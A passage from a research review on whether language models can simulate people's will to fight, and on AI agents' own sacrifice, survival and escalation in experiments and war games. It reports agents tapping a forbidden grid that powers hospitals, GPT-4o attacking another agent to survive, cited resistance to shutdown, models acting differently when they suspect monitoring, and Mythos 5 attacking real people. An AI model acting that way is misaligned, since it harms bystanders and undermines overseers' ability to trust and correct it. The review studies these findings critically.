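Personas are supposed to correct these biases, but a model's answers may depend on only one line of the persona. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated up to 685 respondents in each of 30 countries on 42 questions. When the persona gave only gender, age and year of birth, the simulated country averages had no relation to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Adding education, income, politics and other details did not consistently raise it further, and the country's name alone also gave 0.52.

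Averaging the real results from neighbouring countries, which needs no AI, outperformed even that result, with a correlation of 0.55 and less than a third of the model's error. So an analyst who knows what Latvians and Lithuanians think can make a better guess about Estonians than these models did.

The simulation barely predicted individuals' answers. In the main experiment, the median within-country correlation between real people's answers and those of their simulated doubles was no higher than 0.028. An ordinary statistical formula using five facts about each person reached 0.21. Wang ran the same simulation twice and found that 95 per cent of the variation in answers among simulated people from the same country was random.

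The wording of the answer scale could reverse a result. The models ranked countries roughly backwards on 11 questions, including whether gay people should be free to live as they wish. In ten of those, a high number meant disagreement or another negative answer, and the prompt gave the numbers without saying what they meant. In a follow-up experiment on 22 questions, stating in words what each end of the scale meant removed most of the problem. It also improved the match for individuals, but their median correlation was still only 0.079. Someone simulating an enemy's morale would have no real survey with which to catch such a mistake.

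Wang tested only two small models from 2024, and larger ones do better at placing countries. People's backgrounds are also weak predictors of what they think, as the statistical formula's low score shows. Models can simulate individuals much better when given richer evidence. In work by Park and colleagues, which Wang cites, models given interviews with people, or their earlier survey answers, matched their responses 82 to 86 per cent as consistently as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But an analyst who can interview a soldier for hours has less need for a simulation, because the analyst could ask him directly whether he will fight.

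Groups within a country are hard to simulate too. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict the most common survey answer in each of 98 groups of Singaporeans, defined by sex, age, ethnicity and religion. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4 per cent of the time. Training smaller models on survey answers raised their accuracy for unfamiliar combinations of these traits by an average of 17.4 per cent, but it also widened the gaps in performance between groups when the measure took the size of errors into account.

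One of the most divisive questions was how much people worried about a war involving Singapore. Women over 35 most often answered "very much", while younger women and every group of men most often answered "not much", so a single national figure would not describe either side accurately.

### Too little disagreement, and a way to add more

Simulated people agree with one another too much. In Wang's study, the standard deviation of their answers was only 57 to 61 per cent of that for real people. Abels and colleagues found the same problem in newer and larger models and tried two remedies.

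One way to improve a model's estimates is to give it a description of a person's values instead of their age and job. Researchers turned World Values Survey respondents' answers to some questions into short descriptions of their values, then had models use these personas to answer other questions. Across twelve models and ten countries, the value-based personas usually predicted national averages better than personas based on demographics or nationality. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, whose values the models otherwise represent poorly. The answers also became more varied, but still varied much less than real people's.

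Their second remedy changes the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers. If *p*ₖ is the probability of answer *k* on a numbered scale, the new probability is proportional to

*p*ₖ^(1/*T*) × *e*^(*βk*)

A *T* above 1 flattens the distribution, and *β* then shifts it to restore the original average. Suppose a model is asked how willing people are to fight, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely), and gives the four answers probabilities of 1, 9, 80 and 10 per cent. The average is 2.99. Flattening with a *T* of 2 lowers the average to 2.89. Applying *β* then brings it back to 2.99, with probabilities of about 4, 16, 56 and 24 per cent.

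Abels and colleagues chose *T* for each question using the data on all the other questions. The corrected answers matched the real variety of answers much more closely and were no less accurate on average. In the example, the correction raises the share who would definitely fight from 10 to 24 per cent without any new information about fighting. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether opinion about fighting varies as much as opinion about religion, work or trust in the police. Both remedies also need real survey answers, which a government planning for war may not have from the population it is most interested in.

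### Old pictures of changing countries

Values change, and invasions can change them quickly. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested whether four leading models could track changes in values in 40 countries over about two decades. They asked each model what share of a population would choose each answer, rather than simulating people one by one, and placed the results on the same map of values that Abels and colleagues used.

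When told only the country, the models gave answers that were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest real position. The typical country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so this is fairly accurate, and it suggests that Wang's results from small models understate how well AI can estimate national averages. But the models' answers were often closest to an earlier survey. The best match was, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest survey, depending on the model. Naming the year in the prompt made almost no difference.

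In ten countries whose values had moved in a clear direction, the models captured between 45 and 68 per cent of the movement. They did worst on six countries whose values had reversed direction, where the four models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases. A planner who asks a model about this year's population may therefore get a description of last decade's. The real surveys were years apart, so Daryani and colleagues couldn't test changes over weeks, such as those that follow a first bombardment or a president's refusal to flee.

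### Would you fight for your country?

The World Values Survey asks whether people would be willing to fight for their country if war came, which would test all this more directly. There appears to be no published test of how well language models simulate the answers. Abels and colleagues tested their personas on 35 questions, but this wasn't one of them. Haslett and colleagues used only the survey's questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. Of the ten indicators in the study of change over time, the closest is national pride.

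Researchers could run the test cheaply, since the real answers already exist for many countries. They would need to use countries or years not in the models' training data, because a model might otherwise repeat published percentages. A good result would show only that a model can reproduce what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do in combat.

### Knowing a taboo and respecting it

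Even accurate knowledge of what people hold sacred may not affect what a model does. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, collected more than 2,020 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One is giving a Chinese man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. They asked models about each taboo directly, then hid it in an ordinary request, which might ask for a cheerful message to go with the hat.

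Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 71 per cent of the direct questions in English correctly, but its replies broke the taboo in 87 per cent of the hidden ones. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 76 and 71 per cent. Both models are older. The researchers also selected the hidden questions because they were traps, so replies would break taboos less often in everyday use. The direct scores are hard to compare with the hidden ones because a model can get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right by guessing. Still, many replies ignored a taboo that the same model could identify when asked.

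This matters for sacred values because an adviser rarely gets a question as clear as "Would Palestinians find this offer insulting?" A diplomat is more likely to ask for a draft peace plan with generous compensation. A model trained on accounts of experiments in which offers of money made moral absolutists angrier could describe those experiments accurately and still include the compensation in the plan. Extra training on taboos helped the models in the study but also made them label inoffensive things as offensive. Adding World Values Survey answers to the training reduced that side effect.

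### Forecasting the event itself

A forecaster can estimate the chance that a city will fall without estimating what people value. AI systems have become good at forecasting in general. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.935). A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four of the professionals still individually beat every program.

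Leading models are also probably level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. However, the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, reporting that models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it acknowledges that the sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

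How much this tells us about will to fight depends on the questions, and Wilson's averages pool all of them. Typical questions in the spring tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, includes questions more closely related to war. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of whether the United States would attack Iran, but that depends mainly on a decision in Washington. Questions about resolve would be whether Iran would give way after a month of bombing, or whether a garrison would still hold its town thirty days after an attack.

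If two questions in a hundred were of this kind, a program could get both badly wrong and hardly lower its average score. Matching professionals would also mean little if they were bad at such questions too. Scores in these contests rank contestants against each other, and Astral Codex Ten points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were easy.

Good Judgment argues that a program that relies on market prices has to move whenever the market does, while a skilled person can decide that the market is overreacting. This objection applies particularly well to war. Kyiv's survival had no comparable market price, but the expert consensus was that the city would fall within days. A program that learns mainly from what experts write would probably have repeated that prediction.

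Asking today's models about February 2022 can't settle this, because their training data includes what happened. Researchers could use an older model whose training ended before the invasion and give it only documents from that time, or they could ask current models about future battles. Battles are rare, so the second approach would take years to produce a useful score.

### The few who hold out

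Resistance often depends on a small part of the population, and all the methods here estimate averages better than they estimate small groups. Suppose that willingness to fight among 100,000 adults in a city follows a bell curve on a scale from 0 to 10, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.5, and that those at 9 or above will take up arms whatever happens. A score of 9 is two standard deviations above the average, so about 2,300 adults are in that group.

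Now suppose a simulation gets the average exactly right but has only 60 per cent of the real spread, which is about what Wang found. Its standard deviation is 1.5, so a score of 9 is more than three standard deviations above the average, and the simulation predicts 43 fighters. A planner would conclude that the police could arrest them all in a weekend. The error grows if other people are waiting to see whether anyone resists before they join in.

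Predicting the most common answer is even less informative. If 49 per cent of a town would fight, the most common answer is no, and a model that predicts "no" is scored as fully correct. Calibration can restore the extreme answers a model leaves out, but only in the proportions that other questions suggest. Moral absolutists may be a distinct group rather than the far end of a bell curve. In the studies of Israelis and Palestinians, they were a large group who reacted to an offer of money in the opposite way from everyone else. Adjusting the spread of a model's answers would not have predicted that reaction.

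Devoted actors are also hard to count because they must be both fused with a group and committed to its sacred values. If 30 per cent of a population is fused and 30 per cent holds a value sacred, the share with both traits could be anywhere from zero to 30 per cent, and would be 9 per cent if the traits were unrelated. A simulation that got both percentages right could therefore still be wrong about how many people would fight on. Atran's colleagues avoided this problem in Taiwan by asking the same people about both traits.

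## What AI agents do when the sacrifice is their own

Researchers can test an AI agent's own willingness to make a sacrifice more easily than a population's, because they can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time. Rehm (2026) did this in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, using a simulated lake that could not always feed everyone who fished in it. The agents wrote and voted on their own laws, including laws that removed some agents from the group.

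### Five agents and food for four

Five agents fish the lake for up to twelve rounds. Each needs 7 fish per round. An agent that catches fewer draws on its savings, and once it can't cover the shortfall it is out of the game for good. The fish left after each round then double, up to the lake's capacity. If *S* is the stock, *H* the total catch and *C* the capacity, the next round starts with

min(*C*, 2(*S* − *H*))

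A full lake refills only if the agents take no more than half of it. Rehm ran the game at three levels of scarcity.

| Level | Capacity | Catch a full lake can replace | Catch five agents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 35 |

Under duress, all five can survive if they save enough of the early surplus. Under fatal scarcity, the lake ends up feeding exactly four.

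After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or remove an agent. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game, and the ballot lists the immediate effects, for example "Kate: REMOVED from the game". If a majority votes yes, the law runs in every later round.

Rehm used eight models, two from each of four developers: Mistral Large 3 and Small 4, Qwen 3.5 122B and Flash, GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. None is among the leading models of late 2026. Each group had five copies of one model, and each model played every version of the game five times, so there were 40 groups per version.

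Under abundance, 52.5 per cent of groups without laws lasted all twelve rounds with nobody starving, compared with 75 per cent of groups that could make laws. But this improvement is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six such comparisons Rehm made (*p* rises from 0.035 to 0.211). Under fatal scarcity, only one of the 40 groups with laws avoided starvation, and none of the 40 without laws did.

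To relieve fatal scarcity, the agents proposed 118 laws that would have immediately removed named agents, but they passed only two. Most of the proposals would have removed two or more agents. Agents named for removal almost never voted for these laws, and the others seldom did.

One group of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents was the exception. In the sixth round, one of them proposed a law that removed four of the five agents, including itself. The law passed three to two. Three of the four agents it removed voted yes, so the agent it spared must have voted no. That agent fished alone until the twelfth round, and this was the only group that avoided starvation.

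Agents usually wrote removal laws without naming anyone, for example by removing whoever had been in the game for the shortest time, and learned from the trial run whom the law would remove. In seven of the eight models, authors were less likely to vote for their own law if it would remove them than if it would remove only others. Without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, authors under fatal scarcity voted for 66 per cent of their laws that removed only others and 19 per cent of those that removed the author. Some of that gap may arise because the laws that removed their authors tended to be more drastic, since a law that removes four agents is more likely to include its author than a law that removes one.

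Groups did better when they had an alternative to removing members. Rehm gave some groups a common fund of 100 units at the start. These groups proposed far fewer removals, and ten of the 40 kept all five members alive by sharing the money. Eleven of the 40 groups that used extended reasoning also avoided starvation, but all eleven did it by removing members.

### The same ballot with different notes

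Live games differ in too many ways to show what causes a vote, so Rehm also wrote a single ballot and varied it. The ballot proposes a law that permanently removes one named agent, either the voter or a companion. In the fatal version, the voter reads that the lake can supply at most 364 fish over twelve rounds, when five agents need 420 and four need 336. Some ballots also carried an extra note. Rehm sent every version to all eight models five times, with and without extended reasoning, for 5,760 ballots in total.

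With no note, agents accepted their own removal on 4 per cent of ballots under abundance, 8 per cent under duress and 34 per cent under fatal scarcity. The table shows how some of the notes changed the figure for fatal scarcity, with 80 ballots in each row.

| Note on the ballot | Voted for own removal under fatal scarcity (%) |
|---|---|
| Agents have a duty to the community | 91.2 |
| The same, and a removed agent will not survive long | 73.8 |
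| A removed agent will do well in another profession | 42.5 |
| None | 33.8 |
| A removed agent will not survive long | 22.5 |
| Removal requires a proven violation and a prior warning | 13.8 |
| Agents should put their own survival first | 2.5 |

Rehm's summary attributes the swing from 2.5 to 91 per cent to a single sentence, but each note is four sentences long. Besides appealing to duty, the communal note calls accepting hard rules a virtue and promises that sacrifices "will be rewarded at the end of the game through communal survival". Rehm therefore treats the note's effect as the most that wording could achieve.

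Across all three levels of scarcity, the communal note raised votes for removing oneself by 36 percentage points and votes for removing a companion by only 6. The self-interest note lowered votes for removing oneself by 14 points and raised votes for removing a companion by 13. Rehm's corrected analysis averages the two kinds of removal, so these opposite changes largely cancel and the self-interest note shows no significant effect (*p* = 0.52). The communal note's effect remains clearly significant after correction.

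However, the number of ballots makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the main analysis, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times to each version, so their repeated answers added no further evidence.

Agents also had to state whether they saw an ethical concern. They reported one on more than 90 per cent of ballots regardless of the note, so their stated concern did not predict their votes.

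### Removing someone later

In live games, removal laws were more likely to pass if they took effect only in a future crisis. Rehm tested this with a law that one of the Mistral models had written. One version removed an agent at once, and the ballot named that agent. The other would remove an agent only if the stock fell to 10 or below. Voters passed the immediate version 8 per cent of the time and the deferred version 55 per cent.

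Two-thirds of the agents that saw a summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so they had not overlooked it. When Rehm added a line naming the future victim, agents voted for a companion's removal on 51 per cent of ballots but for their own on only 14 per cent. In a follow-up experiment that varied naming and timing separately, an immediate removal that named no one passed 15 per cent of the time, which suggests that timing mattered more than anonymity.

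But a "deferred" removal would come later and might never come. In the live games, a removal followed 28 of the 31 enacted laws that named a victim, but only 24 of the 66 that named nobody. An agent that disliked removing anyone would have good reason to prefer laws that named nobody. Rehm's design can't separate the effect of delay from the effect of a lower chance of harm.

It also can't show that other models would vote the same way. Deferred removal was more popular in seven of the eight models, and the pooled difference is far too large to be chance. But when Rehm's follow-up counted each model as one case instead of counting ballots, no result remained significant after correction for eight comparisons. None could have, because even if all eight models agree, *p* is 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, and the correction multiplies that by eight to give 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

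### Attack, share or cross the poison

Two studies from 2025 put older models in danger without asking them to vote. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where every step used energy and an agent with none left died. The prompt described the world and the possible actions but did not give the agents a goal of surviving. In the harshest version, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid. Either could share its energy, or kill the other and take what it had.

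GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials. One agent wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50 per cent to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked. It gave energy away in 83 per cent of the ordinary trials and in every "game" trial, although each unit would have kept it alive for one more step.

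Every rate in this experiment is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times out of six in one condition and once in the other. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time, so the effect of the word "game" is worth testing further but is not established.

Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure, sometimes from beyond a strip of lethal poison. GPT-4o went for it every time when the route was safe and a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always crossed the poison. Crossing poison because a user asked for treasure is closer to obedience than to sacrifice, and the results hint that willingness to do one doesn't imply willingness to do the other. Claude Sonnet 4 shared its energy in only one trial in six, despite always crossing the poison,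 while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy but usually refused to cross.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents' efforts to survive could harm people. Four copies of a model each lost one unit of power per turn and had to last 13 turns. They could draw on a shared battery, transfer power to one another, or tap a grid that supplied 10 units at a time. They were warned in the prompt that the grid powered hospitals and homes and that using it was forbidden.

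Mohammadi and Yavari sorted eleven models into three types. Some, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never touched the grid. Others exploited it up to 36 times in a single run, even when they had enough power to survive without it. A third type behaved worse as power ran short. In the scarcest version, all four agents could have survived by taking 2.5 units each from the battery, but the agents that behaved ethically survived only half the time. Almost no agents of any type gave power to another.

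The agents that left the grid alone may only have been following a rule, because the prompt had forbidden the grid. They also had a harmless way to survive, which they failed to organise, so their deaths do not clearly show that they sacrificed themselves for strangers.

### How far wording moves people

People's answers also depend on wording. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72 per cent of people chose a disease programme that would certainly save 200 out of 600 lives. Only 22 per cent of another group chose the same programme when it was described as leaving 400 people to die. However, the experiment concerned strangers' lives, not the respondents' own.

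The closest evidence on people's own willingness to sacrifice is the Spanish experiment described earlier, in which a message about the country's spiritual strength accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in what people said they would sacrifice. By the same measure, the choice between Rehm's communal and self-interest notes accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation in AI agents' votes on self-removal under fatal scarcity.

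The comparison is rough because the Spaniards read a news item, while the agents read instructions about what to care about. Eight models also vary less than several hundred people do, so the note accounts for a larger share of the variation. A proper comparison would give people the same ballot and notes as the agents.

The human answers also had lasting values behind them. In Hamid and colleagues' study, the men's stated willingness to fight fell within one session, but those reached again six months later held almost all the same values sacred. Rehm's ballots had no comparable follow-up, because each was a separate exchange that did not change the model.

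False information can change an agent's decisions as much as instructions can. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve a removal when resources were abundant and the removal was pointless. The most effective message was a fake official correction, which said that the lake was failing, that the victim had agreed to leave and that it would be looked after. Approvals rose from 3 to 37 out of 40 ballots. An agent with perfectly steady values, or a person, might also be fooled by such a message.

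### Disposition, role-play or obedience

Obedience explains the largest swings in the fishery. The communal and self-interest notes are instructions about what to want, and Han and colleagues found that prompting values also pushes towards compliance in general. Even the drop after the note about violations and warnings could be obedience, because the law on the ballot broke the rule in that note.

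But agents volunteered more often as the lake got poorer, although no note told them to. Extended reasoning strengthened this pattern. In the five models where Rehm could match ballots with and without it, reasoning lowered approval of removals by 2 points under abundance and raised it by 14 under fatal scarcity. Of the 252 votes that reasoning changed from no to yes, 155 were for the agent's own removal. This suggests that the models were weighing whether a removal would achieve anything, not only obeying.

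The agents' self-sacrifice could still be role-play. Five fishers with food for four resembles familiar stories in which one person steps aside for the others. A model that continues the story plausibly will step aside more often when the famine is worse, and may do so more reliably after thinking about the plot. Role-play would also explain why GPT-4o apparently changed its behavior when its struggle to survive became a game, since characters behave differently in the two kinds of story.

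An agent that cared about its companions should behave similarly in different scenarios. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only model that both 2025 studies report as unusually well behaved, and it gave energy away freely on Masumori and Ikegami's grid. In Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, however, it was among the models that transferred almost no power. The second task was harder because two agents had to meet at a table before either could give anything. Bad planning might therefore explain the low transfers, but one would still hope for more giving from a generous agent.

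Models respond differently to identical wording, so their behaviour depends on the model as well as the prompt. With no note, Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 never accepted their own removal at any level of scarcity. With the communal note, every model, including these two, accepted its own removal on at least 70 per cent of ballots under fatal scarcity. Across all three levels of scarcity, however, Sonnet 4.5 voted for its own removal on only a third of ballots with the communal note, and on none when a second note added that a removed agent would not survive long.

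Willingness that depends on a paragraph and vanishes when the loss grows fails the test set out at the start, which requires it to survive rewording and a greater loss. Leaders also change people's willingness with words, as Stalin did in 1941. But devoted actors hold out against offers and pressure from the other side, whereas the fishery agents did whatever the last paragraph encouraged.

The agents' preference for staying may be stronger than their willingness to leave. Rehm cites research in which models resisted replacement or shutdown. But the agent had little to lose in the main ballot. It had no history in the fishery and no later round to miss, and removal from an imaginary lake is very different from the deletion of a model's weights.

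### Concern for later models

A different kind of evidence comes from a model that nobody had asked to consider a sacrifice. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, was reviewing routine evaluations of GLM-5.3 when its researchers noticed the model reasoning about its own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes how the model occasionally considers that developers might train on its outputs, so that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and takes this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to produce this reasoning, and it appeared in tasks that mentioned neither training nor future models.

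An agent that thinks this way cares about how a later model will behave, though its current task gives it no reason to. This concern fits what Bostrom expects of software that can be copied. The agent also resembles the devoted actor who puts a value before personal safety.

OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that, during reinforcement learning, sometimes asked for its outputs to be left out of training or for a negative reward. If the model were only trying to maximize its score, it would have no obvious reason to ask for a negative reward.

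It is hard to tell whether any of this is selfless. According to *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models sometimes describe their successors as future versions of themselves. A model that treats its successor as itself is protecting its own future character, much as a person might avoid a first cigarette so as not to become a smoker. The model also isn't making a sacrifice unless it gives up something it would otherwise pursue in the current task.

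Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking, as the model learned to work out what its training would favour. That origin doesn't rule out concern for the values themselves, since parental love also began as something that helped genes spread, but it makes such concern less certain. In the examples from GLM-5.3, the model seems to treat the goals it is protecting as the ones its developers intended. A model with bad goals could protect them in the same way, by behaving well until training was over.

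### When the agent suspects a test

In all these experiments, an agent that suspects it is being tested may do what it thinks the testers want, and it could behave quite differently when the loss is real. This weakness grows as models improve.

An invented example shows how misleading the results could be. Suppose an agent volunteers 90 per cent of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 10 per cent of the time when it thinks the loss is real. If it suspects a test in 80 per cent of experimental runs, it will volunteer in 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 per cent of them. In use, where it might suspect a test only 5 per cent of the time, it will volunteer in 14 per cent of cases. Researchers can't calculate the rate in use from the experimental rate alone.

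Reading the model's reasoning and setting aside the runs in which it mentions a test is becoming a less dependable way to deal with this problem. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, adds that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. Recognising that a lake with five imaginary fishers is an experiment takes much less thought, so a model could do it without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

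Researchers can also look for signs of test awareness inside the model. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked such signs to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the audits for not establishing how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

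Recognising a test could make an agent either more or less willing to make a sacrifice. OpenAI notes that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the testers will reward it for following dangerous instructions. A fishery agent might likewise volunteer because it thinks the experimenter admires generosity, or refuse because it thinks the experimenter is checking whether it can be talked into harming itself.

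A model's suspicion that a situation is unreal doesn't excuse bad behaviour, however. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating harmful acts as important evidence even when a model thinks the setting is unreal.

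That advice means taking GPT-4o's attacks on the grid seriously, but it doesn't apply to generosity. An agent that thinks the lake is fictional gives up nothing by leaving it, so its vote to leave is weak evidence that it would accept a loss it believed was real.

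## What happens when AI plays the humans in a war game

Military planners have long used war games to study people. Players take charge of one side in an invented conflict, decide what to do, and deal with the consequences. Some games train officers, while others explore questions that history can't answer, such as how leaders would behave in a nuclear war. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes the games as a way of studying human judgement under pressure. The players' reasons therefore matter as much as who wins, so organisers question the players afterwards.

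A language model can do three jobs in a war game. As a player, it makes decisions for one side. As an umpire, it rules on the outcome of each move, such as whether a surrounded battalion surrenders. As an analyst, after the game, it reads the transcripts and notes.

*Playing the Adversary* (2026), from NSI, a security institute at George Mason University, describes a war game in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. On each of five turns, the prompt required ChatGPT to consider Russia's priorities and institutions, and the risk of escalation, before it responded. Officers can practise against such an opponent, but a convincing move is not evidence that Russia would make it.

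An umpire needs assumptions about soldiers' will to fight as much as a player does. In most of the military simulations that RAND reviewed, soldiers never ran away, and anyone could confirm this by reading the rules. A language model that rules on a surrender relies on some assumption about when soldiers give up, but nobody can look up what that assumption is.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

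The US military's early attempts to replace players with computers made play more "rational" but also led to more use of nuclear weapons, according to historical work cited in *Human vs. Machine*. That 2024 paper, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compares language models with people in a new game.

The 107 human players had backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia, and formed 21 teams. Each team advised the American president in a crisis set in 2026, with a US carrier group facing a large number of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules for firing a new AI-controlled weapon. Whatever they recommended, the president then set the weapon to full automatic, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties, so the teams had to plan what to do next. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, played the same game separately.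 In each game, a single model wrote the whole discussion of a six-person team, and the researchers ran 80 games for each version of the instructions.

The game offered 21 possible actions. There was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 13 of them, and the same was true of 8 actions for GPT-4. But with only 21 human teams, the figure for an action that half of them chose has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so some of this agreement may just reflect the small sample.

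The models were more willing than the experts to escalate in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second. This doesn't show that models are more warlike than people in general, because their choices were less aggressive when they stated a decision without first writing a discussion. Adding the discussion brought their choices closer to the experts'. Instructions could also have unexpected effects. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often when it was given the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

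The models were worst at representing differences between people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". That would be a serious fault in a simulation of the British War Cabinet in May 1940, where ministers disagreed about whether to negotiate. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to write better discussions. A suitable test for newer models, set out in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), is to compare how much the members of simulated and human groups still disagree after the discussion, as well as what the groups choose.

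### Twenty-one crises without a concession

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 available actions, described in words, ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

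The table shows how far each model went in its 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two.

| Model | Nuclear threats or displays | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of strategic nuclear attack or beyond | All-out nuclear war | Any concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% |

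At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Gemini chose all-out war once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident made an already extreme choice worse.

Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. *Shall we play a game*, King's College London's plain-language account of the study, says that losing models "escalated or died trying". Losing models did sometimes reduce the violence, but they never conceded anything.

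Three models made 42 appearances between them and never conceded, which would normally suggest a true concession rate below about 7 per cent. Because there were only three models, the result is weak evidence about how others would behave. It also can't show that people would have behaved differently, because no people played.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its matches against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. With one, it won six of eight and used them every time. Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of each scenario, because the deadlines were part of the story.

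The models also misjudged each other's will. On the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude held most of the disputed territory. It concluded that GPT-5.2's "resolve may be cracking" because GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Claude had used GPT-5.2's behavior when it still had time to predict how it would act when facing certain defeat. American analysts faced a similar difficulty with Ukraine, because they had to judge in peacetime how people would act under invasion.

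### Where the escalation comes from

Earlier studies had also found that models escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. A 2025 study found similar results in twelve newer models.

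League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same when they set up a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. They ran three versions of the game:

- In the first, the AI players set their own agendas. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.
- In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations.
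- In the third, Red had an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. This time the game went nuclear.

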